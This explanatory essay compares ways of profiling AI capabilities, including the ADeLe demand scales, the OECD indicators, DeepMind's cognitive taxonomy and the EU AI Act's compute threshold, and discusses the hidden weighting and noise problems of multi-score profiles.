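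Each scale describes how much of an ability a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 and above. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

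A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues estimate this level by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's results, using only questions where no other demand is higher than the one being measured. METR uses the same idea in its time horizon, with task length as the demand.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, answers 62% of the selected natural-science questions correctly and has an ability of 4.3. If a tester repeated each of the hardest questions 500 times in the set, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Adding other models wouldn't change its ability either, whereas each new result can shift every model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

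Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can explain why the model fails. Suppose its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for that.

The demand ratings also show that a row of benchmark scores isn't necessarily a profile of abilities. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their questions demand. For nine of them, the two didn't match at all. One collection of civil-service exam questions, for instance, claims to test logical reasoning, but its questions also require a good deal of knowledge and reading ability.

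Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which individual questions a model would get right. Given one question that the model had answered correctly and one that it hadn't, their method gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time. This fell to 81% for new kinds of task and 75% for new benchmarks. A model's average accuracy would do no better than chance, because it gives every question the same probability of success.

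This is good evidence that the demand scales are useful, but weaker evidence for the profile itself. The predictions come from a statistical program that is trained on each model's past answers and takes the question's demands as input. It doesn't use the 18 ability scores. Six of the demands predicted almost as well as the full set, so a useful profile might be much shorter.

The published profiles are now old. They cover 15 models, and the best of them, o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. The scales have no upper limit, but they cannot distinguish current models until someone writes harder questions.

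The studies that found one general factor may still be compatible with eighteen abilities. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models in a sample differ, so it misses any that all of them have or all of them lack.

### Expert ratings and human percentiles

The OECD (2025) has nine AI Capability Indicators, each with five levels leading up to full human equivalence. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. *From PISA to AI* explains that the OECD wanted a measure that policymakers could understand and use.

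Experts assign the levels rather than calculating them from test results. This lets the OECD rate abilities that are hard to test automatically, but another panel might choose different levels. The ratings also go out of date quickly. The OECD finalised the first set in November 2024, before GPT-5 was released.

The indicators can be used to compare AI's abilities with the requirements of different jobs. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD considers a job more exposed to AI when AI's abilities are closer to the job's requirements. The OECD doesn't treat exposure as a prediction of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and how firms organise work.

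In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a coarser description, the Levels of AGI framework, which placed systems on two dimensions, how capable they are and how general. A chess program, for example, is highly capable but very narrow. But two dimensions can't show which abilities a general system lacks, and the company's researchers later proposed a more detailed profile.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

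Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The system's score on a faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms.

Percentiles are easy to understand but can mislead. A system that beats the median person on all ten faculties would be well above average overall. If human abilities follow bell curves and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, roughly as mental tests do, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten.

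Equal gains in percentile aren't equal gains in ability. On a bell curve, going from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while going from the 89th to the 99th takes 1.1. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise further.

| Profile | Separate scores | What determines a score | Systems scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-axis model | 4 | A statistical fit to benchmark results | Models up to summer 2026 |
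| ADeLe | 18 | The level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time | 15 models, up to o1 |
| OECD indicators | 9 | Experts' judgement, on five levels | State of the art in November 2024 |
| DeepMind's taxonomy | 10 | The share of a human sample that the system outperforms | Hypothetical systems only |

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind therefore launched a competition to build new tests, which Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. Even a complete set of tests wouldn't include a separate score for discovery. The taxonomy includes some of the abilities behind creativity, but Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate creativity itself and measure it objectively.

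### What a score can be used for

In *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Brett Reynolds argues that three separate questions arise before anyone reads a total or a profile as evidence of general capability. The first two are whether scores can be put on a common scale (commensurability) and whether a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another (compensability). A profile avoids both questions between abilities as long as nobody combines its scores, but they return within any ability whose score averages several tests.

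Reynolds's third question, which he calls projectibility, is whether a result supports a particular claim about cases outside the test. It applies to a profile as much as to a total. A model that correctly answers a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering questions when someone has supplied the relevant law. Both descriptions fit the results, and asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. The test would have to include requests that require the model to find the law itself.

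Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up answers) because the tools drew on trusted databases. An independent evaluation then found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

Reynolds also separates four roles that a score can play, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Role | Example of a claim | Evidence it needs |
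|---|---|---|
| Description | The model scored 80% on these reasoning tests | Sound sampling, scoring and arithmetic |
| Measure | The 80% reflects its reasoning ability | What the questions require, and how the scores relate to other evidence of reasoning |
| Predictor | Models with higher scores make fewer mistakes at this job | Results from several models on new examples of the job |
| Input to a decision | We should use the model for this job | The costs and consequences of the available options |

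The four-axis model predicts missing benchmark scores well, but this doesn't establish that its first axis measures fluid intelligence or predicts how well an AI system will do at work. A prediction also doesn't have to rest on a good measure of ability, so a buyer could use a score that reliably predicts errors without knowing exactly what it measures.

Reynolds illustrates the last role with a hypothetical law firm. The firm is considering an AI tool that drafts research memos, which its lawyers then check. It requires that fewer than 3% of the checked memos have serious defects. In a trial, 1 of 200 memos about termination clauses and 18 of 200 about notice periods have defects.

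If the firm combines the results, the defect rate is 4.75%, so it rejects the tool for both kinds of work. If its limit were 5%, it would approve the tool for both, even though about one notice memo in eleven is defective. If it looks at the two rates separately, it can approve the tool for termination clauses and reject it for notice periods. A profile with one score for legal work would have hidden this difference, so the firm needs a profile that is detailed enough for its decision. It doesn't need to know the model's general legal ability, because it has tested the work it wants done.

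Finer divisions can still hide problems. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, a model's scores on individual questions moved by an average of nearly 7 percentage points, but its average score moved by only about 0.7 because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

### What the EU's rule measures

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The European Commission can also designate a model that it finds has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

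The only number in the article is a threshold for computation. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens in the training data and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

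Computing power has practical advantages over a benchmark. It has a true zero and no maximum, it doesn't depend on the test harness, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it measures an input, as research spending does in an index of innovation. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given capability, a model that would have been above the threshold could fall below it. The article requires the Commission to update the thresholds and add benchmarks when such progress makes that necessary.

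In Reynolds's terms, the threshold is a predictor that the law uses as an input to a decision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality", of a model's capabilities and of the risks it poses. This standard is demanding because a measure that predicts general capability well could still predict a particular danger badly. Article 51 names no benchmark and sets no passing score, so it also leaves open how to combine the results of several tests.

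Designation by the Commission is closer to using a profile. The recital calls for an overall assessment of several criteria, such as the quality or size of the training data. The AI Act Service Desk adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Neither text gives the criteria numerical weights, so the Commission can respond to an unusual model, but companies may find its decisions harder to predict.

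The rule also limits compensability, because a model can qualify by either route. A model that used little computing power can still qualify on its capabilities or impact, which suits a rule about danger better than an average would.

### What profiles leave undecided

Defenders of single numbers can reply that a profile often postpones the difficult choice of how to weight the abilities. Someone who has to buy one model, or decide which company is ahead, still needs a ranking. A profile provides one without weights only when one system is at least as good as the other on every ability and better on at least one.

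The more abilities a profile has, the less often one system beats another on all of them. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, one of the two systems will lead on every ability in 40% of comparisons with four abilities, 18% with ten and about 11% with eighteen. The abilities of AI models probably correlate more strongly than this, which would raise the figures, but there would still be many comparisons in which neither system leads on every ability.

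People then weight the scores in a profile without saying so, and perhaps without noticing. They may focus mainly on the first score listed or the one with the largest gap. The OECD's comparison of jobs also requires weights. If AI nearly meets one job's language requirements but falls far short of its social interaction requirements, and the reverse is true for another job, someone has to decide which gap matters more before calling either job more exposed.

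Even the way a profile is drawn can give some abilities more weight than others. ADeLe's ability profiles are drawn as radial plots, where each score is a distance from the centre along its own line. Suppose a system scores 9, 9, 1 and 1 on four abilities. The shape formed by joining the scores has an area of 50 if the two high scores are next to each other, but 18 if they are opposite. A reader who judges systems by the size of the shape would rate the same system very differently depending on the order of the abilities.

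Readers can at least dispute the weights in a published index, such as the AGI Score's equal weights for planning and moving a mouse pointer. A committee member judging a profile may weight the abilities differently from one model to the next, and nobody can check those weights in the same way.

A single number is also less noisy than a profile. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets about half right, the margin of error on its total is about 3 percentage points. Dividing the same questions equally among 18 abilities raises the margin on each score to about 13 points, so some of the apparent strengths and weaknesses will be luck. ADeLe avoids much of this problem by using thousands of questions and counting many of them toward several abilities, but only about 300 count toward its scale for understanding other minds.

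The objection about silent weighting is good when many people have to act on the same ranking, as in a competition or a public rule, but it is weaker when users have different needs. A hospital and a games studio have no reason to agree on how much social understanding matters relative to spatial reasoning, so one published set of weights would suit at most one of them. Each can write down its own weights, and any minimum scores it requires, before looking at the models' results.
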